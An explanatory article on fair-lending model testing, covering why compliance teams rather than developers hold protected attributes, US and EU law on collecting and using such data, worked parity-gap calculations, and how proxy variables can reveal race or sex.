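# Fairness testing and correction when only a compliance team can see protected attributes

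## Why are race and sex hidden from the people who build a model?

At many lenders, and some other organisations, one team builds a predictive model and another checks it for discrimination. The development team works without data on protected attributes, which are personal traits, such as race and sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The compliance team holds or estimates these attributes and uses them to test whether the model treats one group worse than another. Most of the documented cases come from American banks and card companies.

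### Who holds what

A lender's data can be pictured as a table with one row per applicant. Some columns help predict repayment, such as income, existing debts and payment history. Another column records whether the person repaid, and the rest hold the protected attributes. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) describes the usual division of work. The compliance team has the whole table and decides which columns the development team may see and use to train its models. The compliance team then tests each candidate model on an audit set, a body of records with protected attributes attached. In the version that Hamman and colleagues study, the development team may also send a fairness query, which is a request for the model's group-fairness score on the audit set. The answer is a single number for the whole model.

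Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), who worked at the card issuer Discover Financial Services, describe the order of work in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*. A quantitative department trains the model, and a compliance office separate from the business reviews it under fair-lending law. The quantitative department then uses the model to score real applicants. Banks call the builders the first line and the reviewers the second line, after the "lines of defence" in their risk management. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) report in *The Fair Lending Model*, an interview study of American lenders, that business executives decide whether to release a model and can overrule the compliance team's advice.

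The compliance team often doesn't know anyone's race either, because American banks mostly do not record it outside mortgage lending. Chen (2018), writing from Capital One, points out in *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* that a card company may need to show that its decisions do not put one race at a disadvantage, even if it has never asked its customers about race. Compliance staff therefore work with an estimate of each person's group, called an inferred attribute. The common method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a surname and an address to calculate a probability for each race or ethnicity. *Black Loans Matter* (Weber, Botros and colleagues, 2020), a paper from IBM and Wells Fargo, calls this "a strange policy framework", since the bank avoids knowing race and then estimates it. Model builders are not allowed to see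 the estimates either. At Discover, according to Miroshnikov and colleagues, the estimates must stay inside the compliance office.

Employers used a paper version of this separation long before machine learning became a concern. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, suggests in its guidance *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Race* that employers with a legitimate need for racial data collect it on a "tear-off" sheet that can be separated from the job application. EEOC staff wrote in an informal letter of October 2008 that employers must keep data on applicants' race, sex and ethnicity so that someone can check for discrimination, but must never share it with the people who select and hire. The letter cites the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, parts of which the commission planned to rescind in November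 2026, according to the National Law Review. As with the lender, someone who makes none of the decisions should hold the data, because without it nobody can detect a difference between groups.

### What the wall is for

American law has two main ideas of discrimination, and they pull the lender in different directions.

Disparate treatment means basing a decision about someone on a protected attribute, as when a lender requires a higher income from women than from men. Intent is central, so the decision-makers' knowledge and reasons matter.

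A neutral practice has a disparate impact if it burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. A minimum loan size, one of Chen's examples, can have a disparate impact if it excludes mainly applicants of one race and serves no real business need. Disparate impact doesn't require intent, and proving it starts with showing a difference in outcomes.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, removed disparate impact from its main credit regulation effective July 21, 2026, though it is unclear whether the courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The two-team structure developed while lenders had to guard against both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Withholding protected attributes from developers is meant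 to prevent disparate treatment, while giving them to a compliance team lets it test for disparate impact, which requires knowing, at least roughly, who is in each group.

The simplest reason to hide race and sex from developers is to keep these attributes out of the model. A developer who never receives a column cannot train a model on it, on purpose or by mistake. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the bank "didn't want anybody putting race or ethnicity" into a model. But this reason alone does not require two teams, because a single team could receive the full table and delete the protected columns before training, and the model would have the same inputs.

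Deleting race and sex from a model's inputs is not evidence that its builders never saw them. Building a credit model takes many small choices: which inputs to keep, how to handle incomplete files, which of several similar models to submit. If the people making those choices could see the racial breakdown, an examiner or a plaintiff can ask whether it influenced them, and the lender has to answer. If they never saw it, the question hardly arises. Hiding the data from builders therefore protects the lender against the appearance of disparate treatment as well as actual disparate treatment. How much of this protection a lender needs is debatable. Hamman and colleagues describe a widespread belief that a model avoids disparate treatment if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. They also mention a proposed compromise, still under debate, in which developers use the attributes during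 training but the deployed model does not. A cautious lender keeps them out of training too, to avoid becoming the test case.

Privacy would be a concern even if discrimination law were settled. People who fill in a monitoring form give their information for monitoring, and the fewer colleagues who can read it, the fewer can leak it or use it for something else. Miroshnikov and colleagues extend this concern to the model itself. They argue that when the compliance office adjusts a model and hands it back, the business units that receive it should not be able to infer anyone's protected attribute from the ordinary inputs. By that standard, restricting access to the database is not enough, because anything the compliance office passes back may contain group information.

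The remaining reason banks keep developers away from fairness assessment is to stop them "gaming the system", in the words of Weber and colleagues. Their paper gives an invented example of how someone might do it. A lender accepts 80 per cent of one type of Black applicant and 20 per cent of another, but 60 and 40 per cent of the corresponding types of white applicant, who differ only in race. If the types are equal in number, each race has an acceptance rate of 50 per cent and the model passes a test that compares the two averages, even though a Black applicant of the second type is half as likely to be accepted as a white counterpart. Hamman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a housing advertisement is shown only to rich white people and poor Black people. If each category has equal numbers, the advertisement reaches the same share of both races but misses the Black people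 who could afford the house.

A developer who wanted to discriminate against a subgroup while keeping the overall group averages equal would need to know who belongs to which group. Hiding race and sex from developers removes that knowledge, but it does less to prevent the same discrimination from happening by accident. An algorithm told to equalise two averages may produce it without anyone intending harm. Weber and colleagues suspect that lenders' compliance tests were already missing discrimination against subgroups when they wrote, at banks that hid these attributes from developers.

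### Measuring the gap at one lender

Suppose an invented lender scores 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 480 | 90 | 570 |
| Would repay | 560 | 120 | 680 |
| Would repay, and approved | 420 | 78 | 498 |

The simplest comparison is the statistical parity gap, which is the rate of favourable outcomes (here, approvals) in the better-treated group minus the rate in the worse-treated group.

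Statistical parity gap = 480/800 − 90/200 = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

In general notation, let h(x) be the model's output for an applicant with inputs x, equal to 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let N_A and N_B be the sizes of the groups. Then:

Statistical parity gap = (1/N_A) × (sum of h(x) over group A) − (1/N_B) × (sum of h(x) over group B).

The formula also works when the model produces a probability, and the gap is then the difference between average scores. This matters in lending because lenders often set the approval cut-off only after building the model, as Miroshnikov and colleagues note. The same scores can give a wide gap at one cut-off and a narrow one at another.

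Lenders also use the adverse impact ratio, which divides the two rates instead of subtracting them, with the worse-treated group on top.

Adverse impact ratio = (90/200) / (480/800) = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

Group B's approval rate is three-quarters of group A's, which gives a ratio of 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The ratio and the gap are calculated from the same two rates but can give quite different impressions. If a very selective lender approved 10 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B, the gap would be only 5 percentage points, but the ratio would be 0.5.

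Unlike these two figures, the equal opportunity gap accounts for who would have repaid the loan. It is the statistical parity gap calculated only among people who merit the favourable outcome, which for a lender means those who would repay.

Equal opportunity gap = 420/560 − 78/120 = 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

In the general formula, the sums and the group sizes now cover only the applicants who would repay.

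The gap is 10 points on one measure and 15 on the other because the second also reflects a difference in repayment between the groups. In group A, 70 per cent of applicants would repay, and in group B 60 per cent. The lender approves 75 per cent of the applicants in group A who would repay and 25 per cent of those who would not (60 of 240). If it approved group B at the same rates, it would approve 90 people who would repay and 20 who would not, or 55 per cent of the group. That is 5 points below group A's approval rate of 60 per cent, so 5 of the 15 points come from the difference in repayment. The other 10 come from unequal treatment of people with the same prospects.

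A lender defending its model will naturally prefer to talk about the 10, and it has a fair argument for doing so, since a loan that goes bad also harms the borrower. But the difference in repayment may itself result from past injustice. Weber and colleagues observe that equal opportunity leaves room for accuracy where groups really differ, but does not repair historical injustice. Equal opportunity is also hard to measure in practice. A lender learns who repays only from the people it lends to, so it would have to guess which of the 430 applicants it refused belong in the "would repay" row of the table.

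The example also shows how easy it is to satisfy one measure without changing another. The lender refused 68 people in group B who would not repay. If it approved 30 of them, group B's approval rate would rise to 60 per cent, the statistical parity gap would fall to zero and the adverse impact ratio would reach 1. The equal opportunity gap would still be 10 points, and 30 more people would have a debt they could not pay.

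### Who can see the gap, and who can close it

The development team at this lender knows that its model approves 570 people, 498 of whom would repay. Without access to protected attributes, it cannot see that the approval rates are 60 per cent for group A and 45 per cent for group B. Suppose it trains a second model that also approves 570 people, 498 of whom would repay, but draws 464 from group A and 106 from group B. The approval rates are then 58 and 53 per cent, and the statistical parity gap is 5 points instead of 15. The team might submit either model, because the two have the same number of approvals and the same accuracy, which are the figures it can work out for itself.

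The compliance team could immediately tell the two models apart if it had both, but it does not train models, so it cannot search for the second one. It can suggest that the developers drop an input, or adjust a finished model within tight limits. Most of the stronger remedies work during training, which the compliance team does not take part in. A typical one has the algorithm minimise prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the gap between groups. To compute that penalty at each step, the algorithm needs the group of every person in the training data, or at least an estimate of it. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) notes that most methods for making a model fairer have a similar requirement, although researchers have proposed workarounds.

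The compliance team can therefore see the gap between groups but usually cannot change the model, which is left to developers who cannot see the gap. At some of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study, developers were not shown the results of a failed test. They were told only that the model had to change, and had to guess how.

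## Which laws keep the data apart, and what testing do they allow?

A developer may have no access to applicants' race for any of three reasons. The law may forbid the lender to ask about race. It may allow or require the lender to ask, but forbid it to base a decision on the answer. Or the lender may have chosen to show the answer only to its compliance team, though no law requires this. A lender that confuses these reasons can mistake its own policy for a legal requirement.

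In the United States the main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) puts into practice through a set of rules called Regulation B. In the European Union the main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data of every kind, and the AI Act. They combine the three restrictions differently:

| | Collecting the attribute | Deciding by it | Hiding it from model builders |
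|---|---|---|---|
| US credit other than mortgages | Illegal, except for self-tests and a few other purposes | Illegal | Lender's choice |
| US mortgages | Compulsory | Illegal | Lender's choice |
| US small-business loans, from 2028 | Compulsory for larger lenders | Illegal | Compulsory, where feasible, for staff who decide applications |
| EU, under GDPR Article 9 | Illegal for ethnicity, religion, health and some others, unless an exception applies | Illegal on the same terms | No specific rule |
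| EU, testing AI for bias under AI Act Article 4a | Legal on strict conditions | Outside the exception | Access for authorised people only |

### What an American lender may ask

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and an applicant's use of consumer-credit rights. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, section 1002.5 of Regulation B governs the information a lender may gather, and section 1002.6 governs how the lender may use it.

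Section 1002.5 contains the ban on collecting, which the CFPB (2017) summarised as a ban on inquiring about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "except under certain circumstances". A card company that asked about race on its ordinary application form would break this section even if nobody read the answers. Because the ban applies to asking, a compliance team does not break it by estimating race from a surname and an address.

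Under section 1002.6, a lender making a credit decision may consider any information it obtains, as long as it does not use the information to discriminate. The official commentary accompanying the CFPB's April 22 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), is stricter about credit-scoring models. Age is the only protected attribute that may be a variable in a statistically sound scoring system, and an elderly applicant's age may not count against them.

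Neither section governs which employees may see which data. A developer who saw the race column but kept it out of the model would not violate either section just by seeing it. The separation between the two teams is therefore mostly the lender's own choice, made for the reasons given earlier.

Mortgages are the clearest example, because the law requires lenders to have the data. Section 1002.13 requires lenders to collect and keep information about applicants for certain loans secured on a home. Regulation C, which implements the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, requires the lenders it covers to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. So a mortgage lender's compliance team can measure gaps using recorded data behind the wall, while a card company's team uses its own guesses about applicants.

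Small-business lending is slowly moving towards the mortgage pattern. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, amended ECOA to make lenders collect data on small-business applicants, including the race, sex and ethnicity of the principal owners. In May 2026 the CFPB greatly narrowed its rule for collecting this data and set a compliance date of January 1, 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, the bureau raised the threshold for lenders to be covered from 100 to 1,000 loans a year and cut the revenue limit for a "small" business from $5 million to $1 million.

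Section 1071 also comes closer than anything else in American credit law to requiring lenders to keep the data apart. Where feasible, it bars underwriters and other employees involved in deciding an application from seeing the applicant's answers about race and sex. If the lender concludes that an underwriter should see them, it has to tell the applicant. It is less clear whether the restriction covers developers, who don't decide individual applications but train models that may decide thousands.

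### Self-tests

A lender that tests its own decisions for discrimination may produce evidence against itself. Congress amended ECOA in 1996 to encourage such testing, and section 1002.15 of Regulation B sets out the terms. The results of a qualifying self-test are privileged, so neither a government agency nor an applicant may use them in a case that alleges a violation. To keep the privilege, the lender must correct any likely violations it finds.

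To qualify for protection under section 1002.15, a self-test has to produce facts that the lender could not get from its existing files, for instance by sending people to pose as applicants. Statistical analysis of existing loan files does not count. Much of a compliance team's work with a model is analysis of that kind, because the team runs past applications through the model and compares the results by group. The law allows this work, but section 1002.15 does not keep the results out of court, so the lender has to rely on some other protection, such as lawyer–client privilege, or have none.

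Self-testing is also an exception to the ban on collecting protected attributes. A lender may ask applicants about race or sex for a qualifying self-test, provided it tells them why it is asking and that they need not answer. It may not then use the answers to judge their creditworthiness. The April 2026 commentary preserves this exception, referring to information that a lender may not obtain or use "for any purpose other than to conduct a self-test". A card company could in principle build an audit set from these answers, although people who choose to answer might differ from those who don't.

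The April rule did not change sections 1002.5 and 1002.13, and it reworded one line of section 1002.15. An American lender can therefore collect the data and run tests much as it could before. The rule mainly affects the lender's reasons for testing.

### Disparate impact leaves Regulation B

For almost fifty years, Regulation B stated that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning a test for disparate impact, to apply to credit decisions. Under the old commentary, a neutral practice that fell disproportionately on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. The new text states that ECOA does not provide for this test. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging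 or disadvantaging individuals" based on that characteristic.

Suppose the invented lender makes personal loans and has two equally accurate models, the first with a statistical parity gap of 15 points and the second with a gap of 5. Under the old commentary, the second model would have been powerful evidence against a lender that used the first, because the second met the same business need with a smaller difference between groups. Under the new text, the lender can keep the first model unless someone chose it or one of its inputs in order to keep group B out.

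That makes keeping the data apart more useful to a lender's lawyers, because developers who never saw protected attributes can hardly have intended to disadvantage a group. But if compliance staff reported a 15-point gap and executives released the model anyway, a plaintiff could use that to argue that the lender intended to discriminate, though knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

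The CFPB gave mainly textual reasons for the change. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. Those words refer to consequences, but the bureau found no such wording anywhere in ECOA, which makes it illegal to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other protected attributes. The old regulation had relied only on committee reports, such as a 1976 Senate report that said courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The bureau did not think such reports could substitute for wording in the statute.

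Opponents reasonably replied that the Supreme Court in 2015 also allowed disparate-impact claims under another section of the Fair Housing Act, section 805(a), which covers home loans and has no wording about consequences either. That section forbids discrimination "because of" race, which is close to ECOA's wording. The bureau answered that section 805 also exempts property appraisers who take account of factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if neutral factors could never lead to liability, and ECOA has nothing like it. The central legal question is probably whether this one exemption is enough to justify reading the two laws differently. If the bureau is right, disparate-impact claims are allowed over mortgages but not over credit cards, even though the two laws use very similar words.

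Some commenters pointed to ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which directs courts to consider how far a lender's failure to comply was intentional. They argued that this wording implies some failures are unintentional. The bureau read it as referring to degrees of intent, from deliberate discrimination down to reckless disregard of the law. That reading is possible but not the most natural one. The case law offers little support to either side. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. The bureau dismissed the favourable decisions because none of them analysed the text closely.

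The bureau also argued that the threat of disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to study how their policies affect each race and then adjust them, which may lead them to treat individuals differently by race. It counted fair-lending analysis among the things lenders were "compelled" to do, and considered any resulting difference in treatment constitutionally suspect. Commenters objected that the bureau had given no example of a lender treating people differently for this reason, and that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. The bureau answered that a neutral policy can still be illegal if it is a pretext for discrimination, and that Congress chose to leave anything beyond that unpunished. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule.

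A few commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could go on estimating applicants' race to test their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws under which lenders might need such tests. It also refused to declare that a statistical imbalance alone can never prove disparate treatment, and left that to the courts. The rule neither forbids compliance tests that use estimated race nor expressly permits them.

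### The lawsuits and the law that remains

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the rule. The first suit began on May 27, 2026, in the federal district court for the District of Columbia. The plaintiffs include two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies with a commercial interest in fairness testing, BLDS and SolasAI. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical analysis to banks and other clients, and SolasAI as a software developer. The plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to ECOA and beyond the bureau's authority, and that the bureau skipped required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also claim that the rule is invalid because of how the bureau's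 acting director was appointed.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21 as planned. Judge Beryl Howell set a deadline of January 12, 2027 for the last brief, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported, and a decision before then is unlikely. The same report predicts that the loser will appeal and that the Supreme Court will make the final decision, and it says the Court's conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

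The court could also dismiss the case without deciding what ECOA means. The plaintiffs have to show that the rule harms them, and Mayer Brown (2026) notes that this is usually harder for organisations than for plaintiffs who have lost money. A court dismissed an earlier case of the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2018 because the alliance had not shown such harm. In the new case, the alliance argues that lenders will stop working with it to reduce disparate impact now that the regulation no longer mentions disparate impact. The two companies may find it easier to show harm, since lost contracts are a financial injury.

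The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Two district courts could now reach different conclusions about the same rule.

Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under several laws despite the CFPB's rule. The Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and the CFPB cannot overrule it, so mortgage lenders still have to worry about unexplained differences between groups. Some state anti-discrimination laws also recognise disparate impact, and New Jersey has a detailed rule on it. The Federal Reserve has a separate Regulation B, which now matters mainly for certain car dealers, and the CFPB's rule does not amend it. ECOA itself has not changed either, so an applicant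 can still bring a disparate-impact claim under it and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading, because courts make the final decision on what a statute means.

A mortgage lender in late 2026 thus has recorded data on race and a clear federal reason to test with them. A card company has neither, and its reasons for testing come largely from state law, private lawsuits and the risk that someone deliberately chose a neutral-looking input as a substitute for race. An anonymous commenter on the rule predicted that banks would keep their compliance programmes much as they were because the state and private claims remain. National Fair Housing Alliance staff, however, warn that lenders will be more likely to adopt harmful policies and algorithms.

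### Special categories of data in the European Union

Article 9 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. Processing includes collecting, storing and using data, so the same ban covers both asking people for this information and using it to make decisions. The categories are race and ethnicity, political views, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, health, sex life and sexual orientation.

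Article 9 of the GDPR does not list sex or age among its special categories of data. A European bank therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR to compare its approval rates for women and men, but to compare them by ethnicity it also needs an exception to Article 9. The American approach of estimating ethnicity instead of asking about it does not obviously avoid this requirement. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2022 that Article 9 can cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, and the sole purpose of a surname-based estimate is to indicate someone's origin.

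Article 9 allows processing with a person's explicit consent, but a bank that relies on consent can test only on those who agree. Another exception, Article 9(2)(g), applies when EU or national law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest and provides suitable safeguards. The AI Act of 2024 relied on this exception. Its Article 10(5) was meant to let providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness, process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It was due to apply from August 2026, along with the other rules for high-risk systems, but never did.

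In the AI Act, a "provider" is roughly whoever develops a system or puts their own name on it, and a "deployer" is whoever uses it. Article 10(5) covered only the provider. That would have worked for a bank that built its own model, but not for one that bought a model from a software company. The software company would have had permission to test for ethnic bias but no customers to test on, and the bank would not have had permission to test on its own customers.

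Article 4a fills this gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a and came into force on July 27, 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new article's first paragraph keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems. Its second extends the permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI, if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, which can shut some groups out of public services.

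This is only a permission for now, because the AI Act's obligation to look for bias in credit scoring and similar high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2, 2027. Parliament and Council brought the permission forward so that providers could prepare. The second paragraph imposes no duty at all on firms that rely on it.

### The conditions in Article 4a

Both groups of firms may process the data only so far as is "strictly necessary", and both must meet six conditions:

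- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias effectively.
- (b) The firm puts technical limits on reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.
- (c) The firm strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with confidentiality obligations can reach the data.
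- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- (e) The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) The firm's records explain why it strictly needed these data and why other data would not have achieved the same purpose.

An internal compliance team fits condition (c) very well because it is small, the firm can name its members, and the firm can log each time one of them opens the audit set. The condition does not require a separate team, so a firm could authorise a developer on the same terms, but the developer's access would have to be strictly necessary. It is hard to call it that if the compliance team can find the bias and tell the developers enough to fix it. If developers cannot fix the model without the group labels, there is a case that their access is strictly necessary. The article covers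 correction as well as detection, so a European firm at least has a legal basis for giving the labels to the people who correct the model. Whether it may then use the labels to alter the model is a separate question of discrimination law.

Condition (d) is harder to apply. A compliance office in the same company is presumably not an "other party", but in a banking group the office may belong to a parent company, a legally separate organisation. The GDPR defines "third party" to exclude contractors who handle data on a firm's behalf, but Article 4a uses the term "other parties" without defining it. On a generous reading, an outside auditor could avoid being an "other party" by working as such a contractor, under the firm's instructions. On a strict reading, the auditor is another party and could not see the data even on the firm's own computer in its own offices, because the condition rules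 out any access as well as transfer.

A cautious firm will assume the strict reading. It can still run the auditor's test itself and pass on the totals. The auditor of the invented lender would learn that it approved 480 of 800 applicants in group A and 90 of 200 in group B, which is enough to calculate the gap and does not identify anyone. But the auditor would have to trust the firm to have counted correctly and put people in the right groups, which is much of what an auditor is supposed to check. A condition meant to protect applicants' privacy could therefore make it harder for outsiders to check how a firm treats them.

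Condition (e) also makes regular testing harder. American mortgage lenders have to keep their monitoring data, but a European firm has to delete the sensitive data it used once it has corrected a biased model. When it retrains the model a year later, it may need to collect the data again and show again that it has no alternative. Deletion shortens the time that applicants' data are at risk, but it means the firm cannot easily compare the old and new models on the same people.

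The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted the idea of an exception but wanted it narrow. Their joint opinion of January 20, 2026 recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text applies the strict-necessity test to everyone who uses the exception, but it less clearly meets their recommendation on scope. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, lists special-category data among the areas where the new law "weakens or complicates safeguards".

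On paper, Article 4a has the same safeguards as Article 10(5), as the preamble states, but the exception covers far more firms than it did under the 2024 act. Article 10(5) applied only to providers of high-risk systems, whereas any company that builds or uses any AI system can rely on Article 4a if it can show a serious enough risk of bias. Each company will first judge for itself what is strictly necessary, and some will end up holding records of people's ethnicity or religion that they previously had no right to keep. Without such records, however, a deployer has little chance of finding out that its system turns down one ethnic group more often than another.

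## Can a model discriminate on attributes it never sees?

After a lender deletes the race column from its data, the other columns can still reveal information about race. A proxy variable is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute, and the standard example is an address. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans. The records do not mention skin colour, but the system uses postcodes to predict default. If people of different races live in different postcodes, the bank may treat them differently without knowing anyone's race. The paper quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who use the computer scientists' term "redundant encodings" for group membership that is also present in other data.

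### What happens when a linear model lacks the attribute

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose 200 of the invented lender's 1,000 applicants live in one district of a city: 80 of the 800 people in group A and 120 of the 200 in group B. Let X be 1 for applicants in the district and 0 for the rest, and let G be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Suppose also that:

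Chance of repaying = 0.704 − 0.04X − 0.08G.

Living in the district lowers the chance of repayment by 4 percentage points in either group, and belonging to group B lowers it by 8. Averaged over each group, the formula gives the lender's actual repayment rates, 70 per cent for group A and 60 per cent for group B. The 8 points may reflect something the lender doesn't record, such as whether relatives could cover a missed payment, rather than an effect of group membership itself.

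A developer now fits the model without G. In general notation, the full relationship is:

Y = a + bX + cG + error,

where Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. G itself consists of a part that X predicts and a remainder uncorrelated with X:

G = d₀ + dX + remainder.

The slope d is the covariance of X and G divided by the variance of X. For a yes-or-no input, it is just group B's share of applicants inside the district minus its share outside, here 120/200 − 80/800 = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

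Y = (a + c × d₀) + (b + c × d)X + (c × remainder + error).

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with X, so a least-squares fit on X alone gives X the weight b + cd. For this lender, that is:

−0.04 + (−0.08 × 0.50) = −0.08.

The penalty for living in the district has doubled, and half of it is really a penalty for belonging to group B. It applies to everyone in the district, including the 80 residents from group A, who score 61.6 although their true chance of repaying is 66.4 per cent. Members of group B who live elsewhere benefit, because they score 69.6 although their true chance is 62.4 per cent.

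The weight shifts only if the input is related to the group (d is not zero) and group membership still helps to predict repayment once the permitted inputs are in the model (c is not zero). With several inputs, the d for each one is its slope in a regression of G on all of them, so the missing effect spreads over every input that helps to predict the group. Deleting one proxy variable therefore often achieves little. If the developer drops the district, more of the effect moves to the remaining inputs, such as the applicant's employer or the shops where they use their card.

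### How weak clues add up

Inputs that each reveal little about an applicant's group can together identify it accurately. Suppose the lender has 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and each fact is true of 60 per cent of group B and 40 per cent of group A. Guessing "group B" whenever one particular fact is true is right for 60 per cent of each group. A better method is to count the true facts and guess "group B" if more than half are true. If the facts are independent within each group, this method is right for 76 per cent of group B and 87 per cent of group A with 20 facts, and for 97 and 98 per cent with all 100. Accuracy improves because the gap between the groups' average counts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while the spread within each group grows only with the square root of that number. Real inputs overlap, so accuracy improves more slowly than this, but a lender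 can also add more inputs.

Two inputs can together reveal a protected attribute that neither reveals alone. In an example from *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (2025), none of the women who applied for car loans were single. Knowing only that an applicant is single, or only that the loan is for a car, isn't enough to determine their sex, but an applicant who is single and wants a car loan must be a man. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as a combination of this kind, in contrast to a name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself.

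Ordinary credit data carry such signals too. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) removed the gender label from a set of credit records and trained a model to predict gender from the rest. Two of the strongest financial predictors were the credit limit and the latest bill. These were also the most influential inputs for predicting credit risk, so they are difficult to give up. But the result shows only that the data contain information about gender, and a credit model will use that information only if gender helps to predict default.

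Free text may reveal even more about protected attributes. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites a finding by Hofmann and colleagues that language models assign worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. A lender that gave such a model its applicants' letters could still have this problem after deleting every mention of race.

### How lenders screen inputs

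American lenders usually begin by checking the list of inputs. According to Black and colleagues, reviewers look for protected attributes and ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then test whether any input is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", as one lawyer put it. A former regulator told the researchers that many institutions sort inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Red inputs cannot be used in a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

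The compliance team has to run the correlation test. In the example, living in the district has a correlation of 0.5 with belonging to group B. The lender decides whether that correlation makes the attribute red or yellow, because regulators have never set a cutoff.

A low correlation between an input and a protected attribute can also be misleading. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, generated 10,000 artificial records in which a fifth of the people belonged to a protected group. For one input, Sharma concentrated the group in a narrow range of values, so that about 91 per cent of the people in one of ten bands were members. The correlation was only 0.02, because correlation measures a steady rise or fall across the whole range. Cramér's V, a measure of association that does not assume a straight line, was 0.61. But it was only 0.19 for another input, a characteristic that 1 per cent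 of people had, about 92 per cent of whom were members of the group. A flexible model could single out the people in that band or the people with that characteristic.

Sharma proposes looking at the most revealing value or range of an input instead of the average relationship. The test flags an input if the group's share anywhere in its range reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires, measured as the factor by which the odds of membership must rise. Fixing B sets the same standard for every group. A fixed threshold of 95 per cent would instead require a 19-fold rise for a group that makes up half the population and a 614-fold rise for one that makes up 3 per cent, so proxies for small minorities would almost never meet it.

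The lender still has to choose the limit B. Group B makes up 20 per cent of all applicants and 60 per cent of those in the district, so its odds rise six-fold, from 0.25 to 1.5. The district would pass with the limit of 19 that Sharma uses in artificial tests, but fail with the limit of 3 that Sharma uses on census data. Sharma suggests taking reference points from inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This is practical, but it makes the industry's current inputs the standard for judging new ones.

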